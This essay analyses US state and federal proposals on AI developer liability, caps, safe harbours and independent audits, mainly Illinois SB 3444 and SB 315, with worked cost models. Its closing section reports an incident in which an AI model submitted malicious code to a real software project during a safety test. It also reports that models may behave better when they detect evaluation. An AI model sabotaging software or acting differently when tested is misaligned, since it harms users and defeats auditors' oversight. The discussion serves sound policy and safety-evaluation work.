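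Under ordinary negligence law, the families could recover their full losses if they proved that the testing was careless and that better testing would have prevented the attack. At $5 million a death, the developer would owe $1.5 billion. Under SB 3444, it would probably owe nothing, because the attack passes the threshold of 100 deaths, the staff carried out both promised steps, and the developer published the required documents. The developer also probably was not reckless, since recklessness usually means knowingly ignoring a serious risk and nobody noticed that the questions were out of date.

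The families would have a better case if an employee had warned the manager about the old questions and he had released the model anyway, or if the protocol had promised something precise, such as a new set of questions for every model. But the bill requires only a "high-level summary" of the developer's testing procedures. Since every precise promise would give victims another way to defeat the safe harbour, a cautious lawyer would advise the developer to keep its protocol vague.

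The duty to follow the protocol ends at release. If the developer had promised to monitor the model for misuse and then let the monitoring lapse, it would still have met that duty, and the families would have had to argue that the lapse was reckless. The families would have done better under a liability cap. With a cap of $500 million for the whole incident, they would have recovered a third of their losses.

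### The dispute between OpenAI and Anthropic

An Illinois Senate subcommittee considered SB 3444 at a hearing on 9 April 2026, along with dozens of other AI and consumer bills. Cutinello (2026), in *Illinois Senate subcommittee holds hearing on legislation to regulate AI*, described the bill as an OpenAI initiative. Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI testified for it. According to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026), she argued that the country needed federal rules to avoid inconsistent state ones, and that state laws could help if they moved towards a federal system. An OpenAI spokesperson said the bill would reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology.

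Anthropic opposed the bill. Its head of state and local government relations, Cesar Fernandez, called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability" (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*). That overstates the bill's reach, since it did not change liability for smaller harms, but it fairly describes what a merely careless developer would have gained after a catastrophe.

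Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that the bill set the bar "very low". She said that the defendant's state of mind typically does not matter in cases about highly dangerous activities, and that victims would find it very hard to prove that a developer had acted intentionally. Courts might not treat AI as a highly dangerous activity, so many victims of an AI disaster might have to prove negligence even without the bill. The bill would still have made their task much harder by requiring them to prove recklessness or intent, unless the developer had failed to meet the bill's other conditions.

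Gabriel Weil of Touro University objected that developers would get nearly complete protection from liability for extreme events in exchange for meeting a very weak requirement. He has worked with legislators in New York and Rhode Island on bills to increase developers' liability. According to PPC Land, he also rejected a comparison with nuclear power, arguing that scientists know fairly well which rules prevent nuclear accidents but have no such consensus about AI. He said that if the government took over the largest AI risks without strict regulation, it would be giving up on reducing them.

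Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI suggested that compulsory insurance would be better, because it would give insurers a reason to work out how large the risks are. SB 3444 required no insurance, so it offered victims no money in place of the claims they would lose. By mid-April even Cunningham thought it "highly unlikely" that the final bill would include sweeping liability relief.

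### OpenAI drops the shield

In May 2026 Niedermeyer sent the Illinois Senate new written testimony. Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* quotes her as writing that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444". She explained that OpenAI had backed the bill as a step towards consistent national standards, and that some people had mistaken its silence about the safe harbour for support.

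That explanation is hard to reconcile with the bill's text. SB 3444 made publishing a protocol and a report only a condition of the safe harbour, so a developer that published nothing would have gone without that protection but broken no rule. The bill never left committee. After three extensions of its deadline, the Senate sent it back to the Assignments Committee on 22 May, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026).

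OpenAI also endorsed the rival bill, SB 315, in its newsletter. OpenAI's *Intelligence as a Utility* mentions the independent audits and praises the bill for focusing on the most capable models and the most serious harms. Transformer reported that Anthropic had also endorsed the bill. In July, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer listed independent audits among the core elements of a good state law and did not ask for a liability shield (Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*).

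### Illinois SB 315: a framework and a yearly audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The main duties in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* fall on "large frontier developers", which are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, including affiliates. Unlike SB 3444, the act has no alternative test based on cost, so a company that learned to train powerful models with less computing power could fall outside it.

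Each large developer must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The framework must explain how the developer decides that a model is dangerous, responds to that danger, protects unreleased models from theft and manages risks from its internal use of its models.

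Every year the developer must hire an auditor to check whether it has complied. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. The auditor must report whether the developer substantially complied, explain any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and to send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

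MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that most of the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, when large developers must start filing disclosure statements and paying fees. The duties to have a framework and an audit don't begin until 1 January 2028, so nobody yet knows how the audits will work.

The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Violations include failing to have an audit, follow the framework or report a critical safety incident within 72 hours. If an agent escaped and ruined $10 million of equipment at a hospital without hurting anyone, the developer would have to report it only if the model had also deceived the developer to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

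The hospital could still sue for the whole $10 million. The act creates no new right to sue over violations, but it also does not "limit any rights or remedies under existing law". It contains no immunity, safe harbour, liability cap or presumption of reasonable care, and a clean audit would not stop a court from finding the developer negligent.

| | RISE Act | SB 3444 | SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
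| What the developer does | Publishes a model card and specification, and documents known faults | Publishes a protocol and a transparency report | Publishes and follows a framework |
| Outside check | None | None required | Annual audit |
| What a victim of ordinary negligence can recover from a compliant developer | Nothing, for errors in professional work | Nothing, for critical harms | The whole loss |
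| Outcome | Not enacted | Stalled in committee | Signed in July 2026 |

### What the auditors will check

The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) notes that the audits will check whether companies follow their own standards. The act lists subjects that a framework must cover but sets no minimum level of safety for most of them. One developer might promise not to release a model that gives novices useful help with biological weapons, while another might promise only that senior staff will consider the test results. The second developer could release a model that gives such help and still pass its audit.

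Developers can be fined for breaking a precise promise, so they have some of the same reason to be vague as they would have had under SB 3444. But an auditor could catch some of the carelessness in the pathogen example. Because it must assess the company's internal controls, it might notice that the manager had approved the release after a glance, and it could recommend a better procedure before anyone was hurt.

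The trade association NetChoice opposed the audits in its *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026). It argued that they would become "theater" because no recognised standards, certified auditors or settled methods existed for such work. It also opposed a ban on releasing models that posed an "unreasonable catastrophic risk" and some rules on child safety, neither of which is in the final act. Its complaint about standards still applies, because the act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards" without naming any for AI safety.

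### Did Illinois need to offer a cap?

Illinois adopted an audit requirement without taking away any of its residents' existing legal claims, and two of the leading developers supported it. This is strong evidence that legislators can require audits without offering a liability cap. It also weakens the case for a voluntary scheme like California's, which a developer with poor safeguards can ignore.

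Legislators did make other concessions. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that amendments answered concerns from Anthropic and others about auditors' qualifications, the content of audits and the protection of company secrets. Legislators also postponed the start from 2027 to 2028 and ruled out private lawsuits over violations. The bill began as SB 3261, which would have made developers liable when their models seriously harmed children. The final act omits that rule and leaves developers' existing liability unchanged.

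Developers also gained some consistency, which OpenAI had said it wanted. The act stops Illinois cities from regulating frontier models. The state can also let developers comply with federal rules instead of its own if the federal rules include equivalent audits and incident reports. This may help a company that faces different laws in many states, even though it does not reduce damages.

New York's legislators, by contrast, included audits in the original version of their frontier AI law but removed them because of industry opposition, according to Transformer. A liability cap might have reduced that opposition, but so might the longer timetable and secrecy rules that Illinois adopted. OpenAI gave its endorsement only a month after its support for SB 3444 caused an outcry, and a company under less public pressure might have demanded more in return.

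### Compliance and candour

An auditor needs access to documents, but it may learn most from an engineer who mentions a test that the company decided not to run. SB 315 can compel a developer to hire an auditor, but it can do little to make employees volunteer such information. The developer may also require the auditor to work on site and forbid it to copy or remove materials. If the developer and the auditor disagree about which materials are "reasonably necessary", the auditor can describe in its report the materials it did not receive, but only the attorney general can seek a penalty.

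If liability protection depended on the audit, a developer that refused to hand over a document could lose a benefit worth far more than $3 million. The developer would have a strong reason to satisfy the auditor, but an equally strong reason to hide anything that might lead to a bad report. SB 3444 provides no evidence about which would matter more, because it offered protection without requiring an audit.

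A better argument for a cap is that it would reduce what a developer could lose by being candid, though it would not remove the embarrassment or any state penalty. Under SB 315, a finding that the developer ignored its own framework could lead to such a penalty, and victims' lawyers could use the published report in a lawsuit with no limit on damages. This exposure adds to the fear of lawsuits, which Ramakrishnan expects to discourage developers from investigating their own models.

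Removing liability would also have drawbacks. Ramakrishnan told Illinois senators in April that lawsuits would not be enough as AI systems became more powerful, but that they provided an essential basis for other laws (Schweikert, 2026, *Amid artificial intelligence explosion, lawmakers debate best path to regulate*). SB 315 largely follows that approach, adding audits while keeping negligence law in place.

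The act also lets the state learn of dangers without relying on the company to disclose them. Employees who assess or manage the gravest risks can report a specific and substantial danger to the agency or the attorney general, and the developer may not punish them for it. Large developers must also let these employees raise concerns anonymously inside the company, send them monthly updates, and share the reports with directors every quarter.

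## Whether a cap would make a frontier developer spend more on safety

Illinois made audits compulsory for large developers, so it did not have to make them attractive. A legislature that leaves a safety practice voluntary has to offer developers something worth more than the practice costs. A developer that wants to keep its costs down will join a capped-liability bargain if the cost of the practice, plus the damages it expects to pay under the cap, comes to less than the damages it expects to pay outside. In symbols, it joins if

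C + q₁wK < q₀wL

where C is the cost of the practice, K is the cap, L is the victims' loss and w is their chance of winning in court. The chance of the harm is q₀ without the practice and q₁ with it.

### A developer that would otherwise do nothing

A hypothetical developer has a model with a 2% chance of causing $5 billion of harm to third parties this year. If that happened, victims would win in court 40% of the time. An audited safety practice would cost $30 million and cut the chance of harm to 1%.

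Without a cap, the developer expects to pay $40 million in damages if it does nothing. If it adopts the practice, it expects to pay $50 million, made up of $20 million in damages and $30 million for the practice itself. It therefore does nothing, although spending $30 million would prevent $50 million of expected harm. Because victims lose most of their cases, the practice would reduce the developer's expected damages by only $20 million.

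Now suppose the legislature offers a cap of $500 million per incident to any developer that adopts the practice. Expected damages fall to $2 million, which brings the total cost of adopting to $32 million, so the developer joins the scheme.

Expected harm falls from $100 million to $50 million, but expected compensation falls from $40 million to $2 million. The victims' expected uncompensated loss therefore falls from $60 million to $48 million, so they gain on average. But if the disaster happens, victims who win share $500 million instead of $5 billion.

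The legislature could have set a higher cap, because this developer would join for any cap below $2.5 billion. A cap just under that figure would raise expected compensation to almost $10 million. But to set it there, legislators would need to know what the practice costs and how far it reduces the risk, and the developer has little reason to tell them.

### When the result reverses

With these figures, the cap changes what the developer does only if victims' chance of winning is between about 32% and 60%. Above 60%, the developer would adopt the practice without a cap, so a cap would reduce victims' compensation without improving safety. Below 32%, the developer expects to lose too little in lawsuits for the cap to be worth $30 million. At 10%, for example, it expects to pay only $10 million in damages, so it would not spend $30 million even for complete immunity.

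Whether a cap changes the developer's decision also depends on what the practice costs. If victims win 40% of the time, the cap can change the decision only if the practice costs between $20 million and $38 million. The developer would adopt a less expensive practice without a cap, and would refuse a more expensive one even with it.

The example assumes that adopting the practice does not help the developer in court, but under negligence law it often would. If the practice cut the victims' chance of winning from 40% to below 20%, the developer would adopt it without a cap. The example also leaves out the customers and investors a developer would lose after a disaster. If those losses came to more than $1 billion, they would also be enough to make the developer adopt the practice without a cap.

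The developer in the example also knows the odds of a disaster and cares only about its average loss. Real managers may be more optimistic. If they put the chance of disaster at 0.1% instead of 2%, they would expect to pay $2 million in damages and ignore the offer. More cautious managers might pay extra for protection against a ruinous judgment, which would make a cap more attractive to them.

### Precautions outside the audit

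Suppose the developer could also spend $6 million on a measure that no auditor checks, such as giving researchers time to follow up odd test results before a release. The measure works only if the audited practice is already in place, and it cuts the remaining risk from 1% to 0.5%. With full liability, it saves the developer $10 million in expected damages, so it is worth buying. Under the $500 million cap it saves only $1 million, so a developer that has already adopted the practice would not buy it.

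| Rule | What the developer does | Its total expected cost | Expected harm | Expected compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice voluntary, full liability | Nothing | $40 million | $100 million | $40 million |
| Practice voluntary, $500 million cap for adopters | Practice only | $32 million | $50 million | $2 million |
| Practice required, $500 million cap | Practice only | $32 million | $50 million | $2 million |
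| Practice required, full liability | Practice and extra measure | $46 million | $25 million | $10 million |

If the law already requires the practice, the cap doubles expected harm from $25 million to $50 million. A cap therefore makes most sense where legislators cannot get a requirement passed, but audits are increasingly being required. Besides Illinois's SB 315, the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on AI, has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). A developer that must hire an auditor anyway offers the public little by promising to do so in exchange for a cap, though it could still offer to meet a stricter standard than the law sets.

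No cap would lead this developer to volunteer for both precautions, because it would pay for the extra measure only if the cap were above $3 billion and would join the scheme only if the cap were below $2.5 billion. If the audited standard included the measure, the developer would take both precautions, because the whole package would cost it $37 million, less than the $40 million it expects to pay outside the scheme. But whoever writes the standard would have to know about the measure, and an auditor would have to be able to check it.

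Weil and Arnold (2025) warn, as van der Merwe and colleagues do, that safe harbours discourage precautions beyond what the rules require. Their *Liability and Insurance Comments*, a response to a draft report on AI policy for California, adds that it would be historically unusual to give such protection in return for measures as light as transparency and outside verification. In the example, their warning is correct when the law already requires the practice. When it does not, victims win too rarely for full liability to produce either precaution.

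The extra measure also makes full liability more effective. The developer would voluntarily adopt both precautions once victims' chance of winning passed 48%, compared with the 60% needed for the practice alone. This narrows the range in which a cap improves safety to between 32% and 48%.

### Developers that could not pay

The discussion so far has assumed that the developer can pay the full $5 billion. A judgment-proof developer could not, and van der Merwe and colleagues conclude that tort law cannot give a company a sufficient financial incentive to avoid harms it could not pay for.

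A cap is also worth less to a judgment-proof company. If the developer in the example had only $1 billion, it would expect to pay $8 million if it did nothing, so it would turn down a bargain that cost $32 million. It would need more than $4 billion for the offer to be worth accepting. If the cap were $2 billion, a company with $1 billion would gain nothing, because it could lose everything it had with or without the cap.

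The leading developers are far bigger than this. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter and an operating loss of $567 million. The Next Web put OpenAI's revenue at $10 billion and its adjusted operating loss at $10.9 billion. The $5 billion harm in the example is less than a month of Anthropic's revenue. Revenue is a poor measure of what a company could pay, especially one that is losing money, but investors would probably put up $5 billion to save either business, so a $500 million cap would be valuable to both for a loss of that size.

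A much larger catastrophe, with a one in 10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, has the same expected harm as the example, $100 million. But a developer that could raise at most $100 billion would expect to pay only $4 million, even with no cap, so it would not spend $30 million on a safety practice to reduce that bill. A liability cap therefore gives developers the least incentive to spend on preventing the disasters that worry legislators most.

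The nuclear industry's remedies, compulsory insurance and shared liability, might help here. But Weil and Arnold point out that if the law does not make a company pay for a kind of harm, its insurer has no reason to measure that risk. Likewise, if a cap means an insurer can never owe more than $500 million, it will not charge extra for a model that might cause $50 billion of damage.

### How much developers have to fear now

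Developers will value a cap according to the damages they expect to pay under current law. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) counted a dozen ChatGPT suits. If OpenAI lost them all, at an assumed $10 million each, it would owe $120 million, a little more than one day's revenue. A thousand similar losses would cost it a quarter's revenue. The suits matter to the company mainly because a loss could encourage many more.

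Current lawsuits against AI developers are a poor guide to what a developer would owe after a catastrophe. They are mostly about what a chatbot told its user, and the plaintiffs can often show the court the conversation. Someone harmed by a cyberattack may have no such record. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of a criminal who uses AI to steal a victim's bank login. The victim may never learn that AI was involved, let alone which model. Even if she does, she has to connect the theft to carelessness by the developer, which is harder if other companies modified the model or built the product the thief used.

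If one victim in four could trace the harm to a particular model, and half of those won their claims, the overall success rate would be 12.5%. That is well below the 32% at which the developer in the example starts to find a cap attractive.

Other features of the courts reduce what developers expect to pay. A case can take years, and most claims settle. Van der Merwe and colleagues also note that judges sometimes limit liability for very large harms because they consider enormous damages unfair. A developer may therefore already expect some protection after a catastrophe, even if it has adopted no safety practice to earn it.

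Agents that act on their own create further gaps. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that the main federal hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when nobody told the agent to hack anything. Gabriel Weil told Bloomberg that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a human "and yet no one could be liable under current law". That doesn't hold in every case, since a victim might still prove that the developer was negligent. But Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, found few precedents on how careful a developer must be or how to divide blame between the developer and the user.

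Legal scholars disagree about how hard these obstacles will be to overcome. Ryan Calo of the University of Washington told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers if they see AI as socially useful, so victims would have to prove negligence while the norms of careful practice are still forming. He thinks negligence law can still improve testing, as it has in computer security. Anat Lior, the Drexel professor who criticised SB 3444, argued that courts can sometimes infer fault without understanding a model's inner workings, for example when a self-driving car runs a red light.

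A cap on damages would also not cover some of the costs developers fear. More than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to keep its documents about an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes* reports that Florida's attorney general wants a law imposing heavy fines, payments to victims and outside monitoring on companies whose chatbots are involved in crimes. A cap on victims' damages would not normally cover fines. A European directive that takes effect in December 2026 will make it easier to claim for harm caused by defective commercial AI software, and an American cap would not limit those claims.

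### Proposals to make developers pay more

If developers face too little liability for a cap to make them spend much more on safety, legislators can increase that liability. This idea has become popular in Washington. Eastland reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead official on AI, argue that existing liability law would work better than new rules. Several members of Congress want to strengthen that law.

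Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* addresses disasters too large for any company to pay for. It proposes letting courts award punitive damages when a model causes a smaller harm that could easily have become such a disaster, even if the developer was not malicious or reckless. The award would depend on the risk the developer took.

Suppose a release has a one in 10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe, which is an expected loss of $100 million. It also has a one in 100 chance of causing a smaller accident of the same kind. A court would have to award $10 billion in punitive damages after the smaller accident to make the developer expect to pay the full $100 million. A large developer might be able to pay that much, though nobody could pay $1 trillion.

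This is the most direct answer to the judgment-proof problem, but it requires a court to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. It also works only for dangers that produce smaller accidents first. American courts would probably resist such large awards, because the Supreme Court has said that punitive awards should rarely reach ten times the victim's compensation. If the smaller accident caused $10 million of damage, a $10 billion award would be a thousand times the compensation.

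**Strict liability for catastrophes.** In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published model legislation for states called the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*. The Act would make frontier developers pay for catastrophic harm even if they had taken every reasonable precaution. It covers at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, more than $1 billion in property damage or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The totals can come from one event or build up over twelve months.

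These thresholds are close to those in Illinois's SB 3444, but the effect is nearly the opposite. In the earlier example of a pathogen that killed 300 people, SB 3444 would probably have left the families with nothing. Under the institute's bill, they could recover the full $1.5 billion by proving that the model caused the deaths, without having to prove that the developer's tests were careless. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) argues that victims cannot reasonably prove negligence when the evidence is inside the developer's lab.

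Strict liability makes a cap more attractive to the developer but less useful to the public. Suppose it raised victims' chance of winning in the worked example from 40% to 90%, leaving only causation in dispute. The developer would then adopt both the practice and the extra measure, at a total expected cost of $58.5 million, compared with $90 million for doing nothing. Expected harm would fall to $25 million, of which victims would recover $22.5 million. If the legislature then offered the $500 million cap, the developer would accept it and drop the extra measure, doubling expected harm to $50 million.

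**Treating models as products.** The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* covers smaller harms too. Victims would have to show that a model was defective, and courts would consider its human controls, the developer's safety and security procedures, and the quality of its testing. Following a regulation or industry standard would not by itself defeat a claim, so a clean audit would help a developer but not protect it completely.

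The bill also requires developers to keep test results, incident reports and logs for six years. If relevant records are missing, the court may assume that they would have counted against the developer. This partly addresses the worry that lawsuits discourage companies from investigating their own models, because a developer that avoided creating a record would risk losing on that issue anyway. It might still prefer a vague record to a damning one.

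The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 federal bill sponsored by Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Dick Durbin, takes a similar approach. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, it would apply product liability law to AI systems and let private parties, state attorneys general and the US attorney general sue. Hawley and Democrat Chris Murphy followed it in 2026 with a bill on hacking by AI agents. According to *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026), that bill would create both civil and criminal liability, and developers would be liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills.

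In October 2026, Representative Lori Trahan released a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). According to Stanciuc, it would hold developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care. It would therefore most help third parties like the hospital in the earlier examples.

Hashim and colleagues report that the discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, require models to meet government safety standards, and make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. A developer would thus be inspected much more closely than under any of the AI bargains and would also face more liability. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety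 Legislation* (2026) calls the proposal a floor that would leave states free to adopt stronger protections.

Neither the CLAIM Act nor the SAFE AI Act is law. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer, and most of it would take effect 18 months after it passed. Still, a developer that thinks Congress might pass either bill has a reason to want a cap now, before its liability grows, and to test its models more carefully even without a cap.

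### The case against wider liability

Critics object that strict liability would make developers too cautious, because they would pay for all the harm a model caused but receive only part of the benefit. Suppose a model would earn its developer $50 million, give users another $300 million of value and cause $80 million of expected harm to other people. Releasing it would produce a net benefit of $270 million, but the developer would expect to lose $30 million and might not release it.

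The developer could respond by raising its price, since users would gain $300 million and could afford to cover the harm. Raising the price is harder if the courts cannot reach its competitors, or if the benefits go to people who never pay for the model. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argued more broadly that two of Hawley's bills, including the AI LEAD Act, would set back American AI and the economy.

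Weil and Arnold, who favour liability, accept that excessive litigation is a reasonable concern in some fields. In healthcare, patients often do badly even when everyone has taken proper care, so a broad liability rule could lead to many weak claims. They think excessive litigation is least likely for extreme risks, where the harmful event is rare and easy to recognise. They would also let developers and their customers divide liability by contract, as long as the contract does not reduce the rights of third parties.

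Lawsuits are also an expensive way to compensate people. If Ball is right that victims receive only about half of the money paid in tort cases, the $40 million of expected compensation in the worked example would be worth about $20 million to them, so they would give up less by accepting a cap. Strict liability might reduce legal costs by removing arguments over negligence, but it could lead to more suits, and the parties could still have expensive arguments over causation.

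The institute's product-liability bill would make developers, distributors and companies that deploy a defective model jointly liable if their own conduct was also a proximate cause of the harm. A hospital could collect its whole $10 million from a small software company that had built a product on the model, and that company would then have to seek a contribution from the developer. The institute's bill on catastrophes avoids this problem because it would exempt independent deployers, software companies, universities and users from its strict liability. Both bills would cancel contracts that make other companies cover the developer's liability.

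Developers of open-weight models would find strict liability especially hard to manage. Under the catastrophe bill, they would owe damages for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes caused by any version of a model for five years after its release. They could not withdraw downloaded copies and might not know who had modified them. Slater (2026), in *Supporting Openness & Safety*, objects that safety proposals often assume a single company controls a product and what happens to it afterwards, which is often untrue of open development.

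A defender of the bill could reply that this loss of control is a good reason to test an open model more thoroughly before release. But some developers would stop publishing their weights instead, and researchers and small companies would lose access to models they could study and adapt. Victims would also struggle to collect from a foreign developer with no assets in the United States, so the rule could drive American companies out of open-weight development while leaving foreign models available for misuse.

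## Whether AI safety practice can be audited, insured and tracked through complaints

A cap that depends on good safety practice only works if someone can check the practice. Australian associations check accountants through codes, reviews and complaints, and insurers have years of claims to study. Frontier AI developers have partial equivalents of all three checks, but their insurers have far less experience, and no organisation yet does the associations' job.

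### Company policies as a code

The closest thing AI developers have to a professional code is the safety policies they publish about their own models. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve that existed in December 2025. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, so it has some stake in their success. In most of the policies, the company names a dangerous ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, tests its models for it, and promises stronger safeguards once a model comes close to having it.

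| Element of the policy | Companies that include it, out of 12 | What an outsider with access could check |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards against misuse of released models | 12 | Whether the safeguards exist and how easily testers get round them |
| Internal or outside oversight | 12 | Whether the review took place and who signed it |
| Protection of the trained model against theft | 11 | Whether the security measures are in place |
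| Ability thresholds that trigger safeguards | 9 | Whether a model crossed the threshold, if the wording is precise |
| Timing of tests | 9 | Dates of tests and releases |
| Conditions for halting a release | 9 | Whether the company released a model that met them |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Whether training continued after a model met them |
| Tests designed to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 | How hard the testers tried, which is a matter of judgement |

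The thresholds matter most and are the hardest to check. OpenAI's threshold for biological weapons is whether a model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" compared with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's is whether a model could "significantly help" people with a basic technical background. If a trial found that novices who used the model completed 30% more of the steps than novices who did not, two competent auditors could agree on that figure and disagree about whether the model had crossed the threshold. xAI relies more on numbers, which are easier to check, but says it "may utilize" them. Meta makes a firmer promise to stop developing a model that reaches its critical threshold if the company cannot reduce the risk.

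An AI developer writes its own safety policy and can change it, whereas an accountant cannot rewrite her association's code after breaking it. All twelve companies expect to update their policies. A company could raise an inconvenient threshold before its next release, and an auditor who checked only for compliance would find no violation.

California's SB 53, which passed in 2025, gave the policies legal force. A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that describes, among other things, how it sets its thresholds, but the law leaves the choice of threshold to the developer. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes a little further by requiring companies that sign it to define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie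 Endowment on how to carry out SB 53, lists how much detail frameworks should contain among the choices California makes in carrying out the law. The level of detail will largely decide whether the frameworks can serve as a code because, as in Illinois, an auditor can do little with a vague promise.

### Four levels of assurance

An audit may involve a week of reading a company's documents or months of work inside its offices. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" to distinguish between such audits. Under the proposal, auditors would verify a developer's claims about safety and security, and judge its practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The audits would cover the whole company, including models it uses only internally.

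At Level 1, which Brundage and colleagues describe as the peak of current practice, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can report mainly on a particular system. At Level 2, the auditor sees more non-public information, depends less on the company's word and looks at risks across the organisation. The auditor takes still less for granted at Level 3, and at Level 4 could rule out any significant deception by the company. They recommend Level 1 for frontier AI in general and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They do not think anyone can yet carry out an audit at Level 3 or 4.

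Higher audit levels require deeper access. Depending on the level, auditors might examine a model's internal workings, its training, the company's use of computing power and the records of its decisions, and interview its staff. In the earlier example, a developer's staff used an old set of questions to test whether its model could help with biological weapons. A Level 1 auditor might see only a summary of good results, while a Level 2 auditor might interview the testers and learn how old the questions were. Even the Level 2 auditor could not rule out that the company had run a better test, disliked the result and hidden it.

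If a legislature made a liability cap depend on a Level 1 audit, victims would lose part of their damages largely because of material the developer had supplied. A Level 2 audit would be a better basis for a cap, but it would still rely on the developer's honesty.

According to Brundage and colleagues, an audit's conclusions can also become misleading within days or weeks because developers keep changing their systems. They recommend periodic deep reviews, further reviews after a major release or incident, and automated monitoring in between. They also recommend that an audit's conclusions lapse once their assumptions stop being true. A cap tied to such an audit could lapse and return several times a year. After an attack on a hospital, the parties might argue over whether the audit was still valid on the day of the attack. A cap that ignored these changes would be simpler, but it could protect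 a model that no auditor had examined.

Contributors to the paper include Ball, who proposed a safe harbour for certified developers, and Weil, who opposes such safe harbours. Contributors did not have to endorse every claim, but it seems possible to agree on what makes a good audit while disagreeing about what a developer should get for passing one. Several contributors work for organisations that assess AI companies and would gain from more demand for audits.

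### The access that Anthropic and OpenAI have given

In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access much like an employee's. Anthropic compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. The company cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

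OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

These terms improve on the position in January, when Brundage and colleagues complained that developers could strongly influence when outside assessments took place, what they covered and what was published. Anthropic gave up its veto, the power that should worry an auditor most, but OpenAI still has a say in timing, scope and publication. Redactions can also change what readers learn. If METR reported that a safeguard failed in 40 of 100 attempts and the company removed the figure as confidential, readers would learn only that the safeguard sometimes failed.

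The comparison with bank examiners overstates the assessors' independence. Bank examiners work for a public regulator, and a bank that dislikes their findings cannot send them away, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI chose and invited their assessors. If a liability cap depended on the assessors' findings, the developers would have a financial reason to keep the assessors, but also to narrow the scope of their work or press for redactions.

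### Why a test can miss dangerous behaviour

A reviewer can check an accountant's tax advice against the tax code, but an AI auditor usually has to infer how a model will behave in millions of situations from its behaviour in a few thousand. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (Center for Democracy and Technology, 2026) notes that tests that reliably measure what assessors intend are notoriously hard to build. It is also hard to predict how people will use a model, and experts disagree about which risks matter most.

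One difficulty is that audits can miss rare failures. Suppose an agent does something destructive once in every 100,000 tasks. An auditor who watched it carry out 10,000 tasks would have about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. If customers gave it ten million tasks a day, it would do something destructive about 100 times a day.

A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. In July 2026, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project. The institute later replayed the scenario with other models and reported the results in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also stated more often that they were being tested. An auditor who saw only the drop in attacks would have written a reassuring report, although the models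 may have behaved better only because they detected the test.

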